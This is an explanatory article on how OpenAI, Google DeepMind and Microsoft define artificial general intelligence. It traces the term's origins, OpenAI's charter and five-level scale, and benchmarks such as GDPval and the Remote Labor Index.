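# How the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft define AGI

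## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with a broad range of abilities at or above human level. Beyond that, the people building such systems agree on little, including how broad the range has to be, how high the level has to be, and which humans set it. The definitions that attract the most attention come from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

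OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed to raise more capital, as its cofounders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission*. That arm is now a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission as well as its owners' interests. The nonprofit still controls it, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put the company's value in June 2026 at 852 billion dollars. Microsoft, whose chief executive is Satya Nadella, supplies OpenAI with cloud computing and is one of its main investors. It had invested more than 13 billion dollars by the time of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under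 new foundation*, and came out of it with a stake of about 27 percent. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman before Google bought it. Legg is still there as chief AGI scientist, and Suleyman later moved to Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI".

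These companies and their leaders have put forward five standards that are easy to confuse:

- OpenAI's charter, from 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems "that outperform humans at most ...".
- OpenAI's five-level scale, an internal ranking that reporters described in July 2024, runs from chatbots up to systems that do the work of an organisation.
- Levels of AGI, a framework that Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grades AI by how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks.
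- Hassabis reserves the term for a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities humans have.
- Nadella would recognise AGI by its result, economic growth of about 10 percent a year.

### Where the term came from

Researchers had discussed human-level AI for decades before anyone called it AGI. The earliest known use is in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud worried that fully automated arms production would push rival states to strike first. By AGI he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially "any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious. What mattered to him was that they could take over from people in jobs such as running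 a mine or planning a battle. (When Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quoted this definition for Google DeepMind, they left out the words "industrial or military".)

The term researchers use today has a separate origin. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on projects that aimed at general intelligence. Its working title was "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he thought this too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He asked friends for a better title, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001.

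Goertzel wanted a term that contrasted with narrow AI, which is software for one kind of task, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. The term "strong AI" already existed, but in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* he gives two reasons for not using it. Its opposite, "weak AI", sounded disparaging for a machine as good at chess as Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel never thought "general" was quite right either, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

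The book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, described AGI as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and as able to learn to solve problems unknown when it was created. The two earliest definitions therefore differ, because Gubrud cared whether a machine could take a person's place, which it might do without self-understanding.

Goertzel helped organise a workshop in 2006 and a yearly conference from 2008. He told Muehlhauser that one of his main goals in promoting the idea was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects.

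### The choices

Because the term "AGI" is so widely used, the people who use it can seem to agree on what it means. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "illusion of consensus". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) attributes the problem to what definitions leave unstated. For example, nobody can apply the definition "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" without first deciding which humans, which tasks and what conditions.

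Aguilera Briones tested this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under one of five families of definition but not under three others, and it could not be settled under the economic family for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 that newer systems have made out of date. But the evidence was the same for all five families, so the results differed because of the definitions.

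The most consequential choice is whether to define AGI by capability or by effect. A capability definition depends on what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, while an effect definition depends on what the system has changed in the world, such as profit or output. If a laboratory had a model that could do every office job in the country but kept it on its own servers, AGI would exist under a capability definition but not yet under an effect definition. Large effects can also occur without the capability, as when electrification transformed output without any intelligent machine. Of the five standards, only Nadella's is plainly an effect definition. The charter definition reads as a capability definition measured in economic terms, which brings it close to an effect definition because, as Aguilera Briones points out, it is hard to settle whether a system could feasibly replace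 workers until somebody deploys it.

Most capability definitions depend little on how a system gets its results. Burnell and colleagues look only at what a system accomplishes, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Levels of AGI, like Gubrud's definition, does not require consciousness. François Chollet, an AI researcher, instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a system that gained a great many skills in training could still do badly by his measure.

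A definition also has to settle which tasks count. Burnell and colleagues would test ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, while the charter definition covers economically valuable work. These only partly overlap, since comforting a grieving friend takes social cognition but is unpaid, and plumbing is paid work that also requires physical skill. Gubrud's examples included piloting an aeroplane. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Levels of AGI counts physical abilities towards a system's generality (the range of tasks it can do at a given standard) but does not require them. It does require some metacognition, meaning a grasp of one's own thinking, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification.

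A definition that refers to "human level" must also say which people it means. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the median person in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper about what might come after AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Levels of AGI compares AI with people who have the skill in question, and *AGI Defined*, a short summary of the framework, puts the cut-offs for the framework's middle grades at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of that group. Suleyman and his coauthor Michael Bhaskar, quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, require AI to perform better than "the smartest humans".

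The choice of comparison group makes a large difference. A system could draft contracts better than the median adult, who has never drafted one, and worse than every practising lawyer. It is easy to confuse these comparisons, even within one company. Genewein and colleagues equate their median human with the "competent" grade in Levels of AGI, although that grade refers to the median among skilled people.

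Human performance also improves with better tools and schooling, so Genewein and colleagues fix their threshold at the individual performance of today's humans. Burnell and colleagues would compare the machine with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, giving both the same instructions and the same access to tools.

Whether a system must manage most of the tasks or all of them matters because present systems have uneven abilities. They are far above most people at some tasks and below them at others, a pattern that researchers call jaggedness. A system that outdoes nearly everyone at nine of the ten faculties but cannot form lasting memories passes if the standard is "most" and fails if it is "all". Genewein and colleagues ask only for most cognitive tasks, and even so they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of them. Under an "all" standard, the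 first system to qualify would presumably be even further ahead, since it would have kept improving elsewhere while its last weakness remained.

Autonomy is how far a system works without human direction. An accountant might give a model one document at a time and check every step, or tell it to audit the company and report back in a week. The charter definition covers only systems that can do the second, or something close to it. Levels of AGI rates autonomy on a separate scale, from tools under a person's control to agents that act independently. Aguilera Briones has no objection to either approach, but considers it a fault to leave autonomy out, because an assessor then cannot know whether to count work that the system did only when a person prompted it.

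Some definitions include cost. Expert surveys have asked when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. By that standard, a system that spends $1,000 of computing on a $100 job would not qualify. Such a condition may only delay the point at which a system qualifies. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Definitions mention reliability, a separate condition, less often. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task. A model that books the right flight nine times in ten is technically impressive but too unreliable to do a travel agent's job.

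Finally, someone has to decide whether a system meets the definition. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tests and the results. Without that, one company can write the definition, choose the tasks and announce the outcome. Aguilera Briones adds that a definition is less fit to serve as a public standard if its author profits from it, though that doesn't make it false. The question mattered financially to OpenAI and Microsoft because AGI was a term in their contract. That term ceased to have any force in April 2026, according to Simon Willison's (2026) reading of the revised contract.

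## OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter is about a page long, and it defines AGI in part of one sentence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not list the work, suggest a way to measure it or name anyone to judge the result, so careful people can disagree over any phrase in the definition.

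### The definition, phrase by phrase

A model that can audit a company and report back in a week works autonomously in the way a contractor does. But someone at the company still has to choose the job, collect the ledgers and describe what the report should look like. A good finance director does all that unasked, and may also notice three months ahead that the company will run out of money. The model is "highly autonomous" if the phrase means working like a contractor, but not if it means doing the finance director's job. Law or caution can also prevent a system from working alone even when it is capable of doing so. For example, a model might be able to prescribe drugs safely by itself but still need supervision in a country where a doctor must sign every prescription.

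Because the definition uses the plural "systems", read literally it also covers a collection of specialized programs that outperform humans at most economically valuable work only when taken together. One might prepare tax returns, another might read X-rays, and thousands more might do other jobs. None of them would be general in the sense Goertzel wanted when he contrasted AGI with narrow AI. OpenAI probably meant a single kind of system that can do most jobs, given the word "general" in the term.

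"Outperform humans" leaves open which humans, and whether they may use AI themselves. A model could outperform an unaided accountant years before it outperforms one who uses the same model and corrects its mistakes. If the accountant may use the model, AGI arrives only when the person's contribution no longer improves the result. It is also unclear whether matching humans at a lower price counts. Most customers would take a machine translation that is as good as a professional's at a hundredth of the price, but it hasn't outperformed the professional's on quality.

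The meaning of "most" depends on what one counts. In a hypothetical economy with 100 kinds of task, sixty are routine, such as checking invoices, and each takes a million hours of work a year at $20 an hour. The other forty are skilled, such as negotiating contracts, and each takes one and a half million hours a year at $60 an hour. A new system outperforms humans at every routine task and at none of the skilled ones.

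| Measure | Routine tasks (system is better) | Skilled tasks (humans are better) | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Hours a year | 60 million | 60 million | 50% |
| Wages a year | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion | 25% |

The system is AGI if we count tasks, but it falls far short if we count wages and just short if we count hours, since exactly half isn't most. Counting tasks is the least trustworthy measure because the result depends on how finely someone has divided up the work. If a statistician split each skilled task into two, the system would outperform humans at 60 of 140 tasks, or 43 percent, and would no longer be AGI, although neither the system nor the economy had changed.

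Weighting tasks by wages has a different flaw. Once employers use the system for routine tasks, the price of those tasks will fall. If it fell from $20 an hour to $2, routine work would shrink from 25 percent of total pay to about 3 percent, and the system would seem further from AGI than before anyone used it. Anyone who weights tasks by pay therefore has to use wages from before employers adopted the system.

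This is one reason why it matters whether "economically valuable work" means the work of 2018 or the work of today. The other is that people move into new jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs they took up next. If AI worked like that, it could master most of the jobs of 2018 and still fail to meet the definition when applied to today's work. Mazeika and colleagues expect AI to be different, because a system that could do all current remote work, without merely having been tuned to it, would probably have the general skills to learn the new jobs too. If they are right, the choice of year affects the date of AGI less than it might seem to.

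It is also unclear whether the phrase covers physical work or only desk work. Cooking, nursing and bricklaying are all economically valuable, and OpenAI made no exception for them. If they count, a system that cannot control a body would have to outperform humans at enough computer work to make up a majority of all work. Because office workers tend to earn more per hour than cooks, such a system might reach that majority when work is measured by wages but not when it is measured by hours.

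### What the definition does in the charter

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so what the mission involves depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means machines that outdo people at most paid work, much of the mission has to be about who gets the proceeds, because most people live on wages. Consistent with this, the charter's first principle is "broadly distributed benefits", under which OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled even if others built AGI, provided its work had helped them.

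The charter also uses the definition in a promise about competitors. OpenAI was worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

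Success here means building AGI, so the more lenient the definition of AGI, the sooner OpenAI has to stop competing. Suppose OpenAI thinks a careful rival has a 70 percent chance of building, within two years, a system that outperforms humans at most desk work, and a 20 percent chance of building one that does so at most work of all kinds, including physical work. OpenAI should stop competing now if only desk work counts, but it can carry on if physical work counts too.

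OpenAI itself would decide whether the rival is value-aligned, how good the rival's chances are and what "close" means, and it named no outsider who could overrule it. It is also unclear what should happen if OpenAI and the rival are equally close. A company that wanted to avoid keeping the promise could easily find a reason. Still, the promise was unusually specific for a document of this kind, since it included a probability and a number of years. In a 2023 statement about its plans for AGI, OpenAI still listed the clause among the arrangements meant to align its incentives with a good outcome, alongside a cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's control.

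### Other wordings

OpenAI and its leaders have not kept to the charter's 2018 wording. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems", but kept the rest of the phrase. Taken literally, this is a weaker requirement, since payroll software is automated but doesn't determine what work needs doing. They probably didn't intend a change, since they went on to describe a computer system that does its work "with minimal human input". They also compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company", which suggests a system that decides what to do rather than one that only carries out assigned tasks. Their example was a network of computerised doctors that builds up more clinical experience than any human could.

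The 2023 statement defines AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition leaves out work, autonomy and economic value. A model that answers any question brilliantly but loses track of a project after a day might be generally smarter than humans and still not meet the charter's definition. Conversely, a system that never sleeps, makes few mistakes and reads a thousand pages a minute could outperform people at most jobs without being smarter than they are in the usual sense.

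In the same statement, OpenAI called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and argued for releasing gradually stronger systems so that society could adapt. It also singled out AI that can accelerate science as "perhaps more impactful than everything else". By 2025 Altman was emphasizing scientific discovery more when he talked about AGI. This standard is harder than the charter's because few employees could make an important discovery in physics, but it is also easier because research is a small part of paid work. A system could be a great physicist and still be unable to do almost any of the jobs in a typical town.

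OpenAI has never settled on one definition of AGI. In November 2026 the *About* page on its website still defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", while the charter, on the same site, defines it in terms of work. The company's contract with Microsoft reportedly involved a third standard, 100 billion dollars in profit.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of what guides its work. It sets out five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The charter mentions AGI twelve times. *Our principles* is longer but mentions it twice, once in restating the mission and once in a reference to "other AGI efforts", and doesn't define it. Altman also writes of "truly general AI", which he wants to put in the hands of as many people as possible, and of "superintelligence",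 which he doesn't want a few companies to control, but he defines neither term.

According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the charter was mainly about safety and long-term risk, while the new principles treat AI more as a tool that is already changing work, education and administration. Euronews (2026), also comparing the two, highlighted Altman's view that society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability". This view gives OpenAI a reason to care less about how it defines AGI, because if the company releases each level in turn and society adjusts before the next, no single moment has to count as the arrival of AGI.

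The new text omits the promise to stop competing and assist. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to make sure that they have solved serious problems "before proceeding further". This is vaguer than the promise, because Altman doesn't say what would start such a period or undertake to stop competing with anyone. It is also broader in some respects, because it involves governments, covers social problems and could apply even when OpenAI was in the lead. The charter's promise applied only if another project was about to reach AGI first.

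OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise. Altman's statement of principles doesn't mention the charter, and four months later, in August 2026, the full charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the promise and the definition intact. By its own terms, the charter is supposed to guide the company throughout the development of AGI. Altman did write that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't explain why he left out the best-known commitment about rivals. It is harder to tell how much the promise still influences decisions inside the company, but the latest evidence, its absence from Altman's statement, suggests not very much.

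### Measuring paid work with GDPval

OpenAI's researchers have built a test that comes close to measuring what the charter describes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP, and in each sector chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighting the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. Together, people in the 44 occupations earn about 3 trillion dollars a year.

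Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. To score a model, other experts in the same occupation compare its product with a human professional's without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. The researchers did this for 220 of the tasks, and each comparison took over an hour. They concede that the experts could sometimes have guessed which product was the model's, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name.

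Patwardhan told Axios that the test was "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI" (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). The best result at the time came from a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Judges rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 percent of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026).

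GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent amounts to outperforming humans at most of these tasks even if ties don't count, because it won 60 percent of its comparisons and tied 14 percent. The standard GPT-5.2, set to think for as long as possible, scored 71 percent in total, but it won only 50 percent and tied the other 21. It passes comfortably if matching a professional is enough, but not if "outperform" has its usual meaning, which would require it to win more than half.

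The score also depends on the instructions the model receives. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues added general instructions to check the work carefully and look at the finished pages, the squares disappeared and the share of comparisons the model won rose by five percentage points. An assessor measuring what a system can do would count the higher figure, but one applying the "highly autonomous" requirement might not, because a good employee doesn't need to be told to check a document before sending it.

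More recent models have almost certainly improved on 74 percent, but the current public ranking doesn't show by how much. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, an independent version of the test, has Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 1,866 points, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. The points come from comparing models with one another and not with human work, as Brand and Burnham explain of the version they examined, so they don't show how often a model beats a professional. OpenAI also left GDPval out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026), although Brockman said at the time that he personally thinks AGI is here.

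Even a perfect score would cover only part of the charter's definition. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work, which is a large share of paid work, and tasks that require conversation with other people, company software or knowledge that experienced workers have but never write down. Every occupation contributes the same number of tasks, so the overall score doesn't reflect the hours or wages in each. The most serious gap is autonomy, because each request contains everything the model needs to know, whereas employees often have to find out what the job is. Models did worse when the researchers withheld some of the context. The researchers' estimates of savings also assume human involvement. In their main scenario, an expert reviews the model's output, tries the model again if the output isn't good enough and does the task personally if that fails too.

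### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

A month of a freelancer's work tests autonomy better than a day of an employee's. The projects in the Remote Labor Index aren't quite that long, but they take a human professional 29 hours on average, and some take more than 100. Mazeika and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork who had already done the work for a client. Brand and Burnham mention a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments.

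An AI agent gets the original brief and input files and has to deliver the finished project. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. When Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. The failures were often basic, such as corrupted files, childlike drawings, or eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

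The best score has since risen very quickly, from about 4 percent in February 2026 to 15.8 percent in July. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the July score, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its successor Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score.

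Some of the increase is due to better test conditions. Brand and Burnham point out that in the first round the agents had one hour per project and little of the software a designer would normally have. The organisers later extended the time and installed more programs, and the July results came from agents with better supporting software as well as newer models. The original 2.5 percent therefore probably understated what the models of 2025 could do, but not plausibly by enough to explain away the rise to 41.3 percent.

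The index also provides a real example of how counting tasks differs from counting money. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these were mostly cheap ones. Clients had paid $1,720 for them, or 1.2 percent of the $143,991 paid for the whole set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed 2.1 percent of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280, about 50 percent more than Grok's $858.

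At 41.3 percent, the best agent still fails at more projects than it completes, so it doesn't meet the charter's standard even for this kind of work. GPT-5.2 Pro, a much older model, met it on GDPval. The results are compatible because the tests divide work differently. GDPval tests parts of a job, mostly research and writing, with all the materials prepared. The index tests whole projects, most of which involve images, sound or video, which models find harder than text. The charter's word "work" could refer to either. Success at scientific discovery also doesn't necessarily mean similar success at paid projects. Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing, so it looks considerably closer to AGI by the standard of scientific discovery that Altman stressed in 2025 than by the standard of freelance work.

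Like GDPval, the index omits physical work. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. Both kinds of work are common, and both require a kind of autonomy that a written brief doesn't test. The researchers also left out back-end programming, which produces the parts of software that users never see, because evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web browser. Models are good at writing code, so including more of it would presumably have raised their scores. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

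Brand and Burnham think even very high scores on both tests would not mean AI had taken over whole jobs. They expect something closer to what has happened to programmers, who now spend less time writing code and more time delegating and checking it. AI might then do most of the tasks in an occupation better than people do, while people still decided which tasks to do. On a strict reading of "highly autonomous", this would not yet be AGI.

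### Why paid work?

The charter's definition covers only work that markets value, which leaves out much that is useful. Someone who looks after an ageing parent at home does difficult and important work for no pay. A volunteer who maintains free software that thousands of companies rely on may also earn nothing. When work is paid, the pay depends on scarcity and bargaining power as well as usefulness. Under the charter's definition, a system could be AGI without being able to settle a quarrel between neighbours, and it seems strange to call such a system generally intelligent.

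Part of the objection depends on reading "economically valuable" as "paid". Economists can estimate the value of unpaid work from what it would cost to hire someone to do it. By that method, looking after a parent, housework and volunteering are economically valuable even when nobody is paid for them. The method doesn't work for friendship or other activities that lose their purpose when someone is paid to do them.

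The better defence is that paid work can be observed. People have recorded what the tasks are, how long they take and what they cost, and a customer has usually decided whether the result was worth having. Mazeika and colleagues could use real briefs and real prices because the transactions had already taken place. No comparable records exist for wisdom, or for being "generally smarter than humans". Testing a model on the work itself can also show what it is capable of before many employers have bought it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that figures on adoption and growth arrive late, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread after their invention.

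This defence is stronger for the price of work than for its quality, because someone still has to judge whether the machine did the job better, and people who know the job disagree. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators mainly had to decide whether a client would accept the work, and they agreed 94 percent of the time, though Mazeika and colleagues expect that figure to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. In GDPval, experts had to decide which of two products was better, and they agreed 71 percent of the time.

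## OpenAI's reported five-level scale

A system either meets the charter's definition or doesn't, so the definition can't be used to describe partial progress. On 9 July 2024, OpenAI's leaders showed employees a five-level scale meant to do this, and Bloomberg reported it two days later in *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. A spokesperson confirmed that the scale had been presented at an all-hands meeting and said the company had told employees where it thought it stood. Senior leaders had drawn up the levels but still considered them a work in progress, and might change them after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

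Bloomberg also reproduced an internal document that briefly describes each level. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists these descriptions, which differ slightly from those in Bloomberg's article.

| Level | Name | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | AI of the kind available in 2024, which can converse with people |
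| 2 | Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organisations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same |

OpenAI's executives told employees that the company was at level one and about to reach level two. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, thought this position was convenient because it showed that OpenAI was neither lagging nor leaping ahead unnecessarily.

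Two months later OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that plans its approach before it answers. Altman said that o1 took the company to the beginning of level two, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). He added that the move from level one to level two had taken a while, but that level two "enables level three relatively quickly". He was firmer at OpenAI's developer conference at the start of October, where he said that the company had "clearly got to level two" with o1. The video commentary *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024) includes a recording of his answer.

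OpenAI's leaders seem never to have assigned a model to level three as plainly as that, though the company has released products that it calls agents. One is deep research, which searches the internet and writes a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) calls it the company's "next agent" but doesn't mention a level.

### What the levels measure

The scale names five kinds of system but doesn't specify how well a system must perform to qualify. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI does, using percentiles of skilled people. Without such a threshold, whether a system has reached a level depends on which test one picks. The video's maker thought it had become easier to devise a reasoning test that o1 would pass and an educated adult would fail than the reverse. But people still beat the models on a test he had written himself, and o1-preview scored only 7.7 percent on SciCode, a set of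 programming problems from scientific research. He considered SciCode more suitable for level four than level two, which is reasonable, but the published descriptions don't specify which tests belong to which level.

The two versions of the scale also set different standards. Deep research is an agent according to the internal document, because it takes actions. But it finishes in tens of minutes, so it isn't one if an agent must be able to keep going for several days. Judged by running time, a system would look less like an agent if it did the same work twice as fast. It makes more sense to measure how long the work would take a person, and OpenAI says deep research does what would take a person many hours. Level four is also ambiguous, because a search engine that finds a forgotten patent has aided in invention without inventing anything.

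A deeper problem is that the levels describe different properties. Reasoning is an ability, being an agent is a way of working, and doing the work of an organisation is a matter of scope. One system might prove difficult theorems but need a person to prompt it at every step, which would put it at level two, or perhaps four. Another might run a small online shop for a year, ordering stock and answering customers, with quite ordinary reasoning. The shop system seems to belong at level five because it does the work of an organisation, if a very simple one, but few people would consider it the more advanced AI.

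For the same reason, systems don't have to reach the levels in order. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, along with formal versions of many of the proofs. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Even so, a model that produces new mathematics is at least aiding in invention. In the same month, OpenAI's agents failed to finish most of the half-day research tasks its staff gave them without human help. OpenAI's systems were therefore doing some level-four work while still unreliable at level three.

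The scale is easier to defend as a rough forecast of what OpenAI would build next, and Altman himself used the word "roughly" when he listed the levels at the conference. Chatbots came first, then reasoning models, then agents. Altman's explanation of why reasoning would lead to agents is plausible, because a system that can plan and compare approaches is better equipped for a long job than one that answers immediately.

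### Which level would be AGI?

Goldman pointed out that AGI appears nowhere on the scale. It might be level four, level five or some later level that OpenAI hasn't described. The charter's test, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, doesn't correspond neatly to any of the levels.

The argument for level four is that most jobs don't require more. A bookkeeper has to solve problems and work without constant instructions, but rarely has to invent anything and never has to do the work of a whole firm. If each level includes the abilities of those below it, an innovator can reason, work alone for days and invent things, which most employees can't do, so it should be able to outperform people at most jobs. A sufficiently good agent at level three might do so too. But the argument fails if the levels aren't cumulative, because a model could then suggest promising new alloys and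 still be unable to process an insurance claim.

Level five has the advantage of describing work. Organisations have to find customers, notice their own mistakes and plan for the next year, as well as carry out everyday tasks. A system that could run most kinds of organisation by itself would have to be good at most jobs. Level five also fits Brockman and Sutskever's comparison of AGI to a hyper-effective company. However, the scale doesn't specify which organisation the system has to replace, or whether it has to do the work better than people do. A system that could replace a three-person design agency might meet the description but fall far short of the charter's definition.

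But if "organisation" means a hospital or a carmaker, level five requires much more than the charter does, because no single person can do all the work of either. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* objects that the higher levels are really about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds in many fields.

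The charter's threshold probably lies below this demanding version of level five. If AI could outperform people at most individual jobs, it would meet the charter's definition even if humans still ran every company. But reaching level four wouldn't show that AI had crossed the threshold, since a system can be inventive and still be bad at most paid work.

### The research intern and the automated researcher

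Altman told the 2024 conference that OpenAI used levels because the word AGI had "become so overloaded". He also suggested a milestone, an AI system materially better at AI research than all of OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in October 2025 he announced two goals of this kind, predicting an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On a livestream that month, he said it was much more useful to state and define such a goal than to try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

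People who disagree about whether AGI must be able to cook or feel can still agree on whether a program has completed an experiment, and a target date lets outsiders see whether the company was late. AI research also matters more than most occupations because a system that is good at it can help build its own successor, a process OpenAI calls recursive self-improvement. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, a short comment on OpenAI's progress report, suggested that this process was the company's "new AGI". Recursive self-improvement is also dangerous. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules just as the company described its progress.

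That progress report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on 6 September and announced that the company had reached the first goal. By a research intern, OpenAI means a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days. This is a modest standard because people define the tasks and may intervene along the way. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the assessment itself.

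Much of OpenAI's evidence was about how heavily researchers used agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a hopeless idea adds a full workday to that total, so the figure doesn't show that agents did three times as much useful work as people.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. By this measure, success generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with calling the system an intern, since interns are supposed to be supervised, but it would count heavily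 against calling the system highly autonomous.

OpenAI published further measurements on 18 November, this time of how often agents finished tasks without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
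| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

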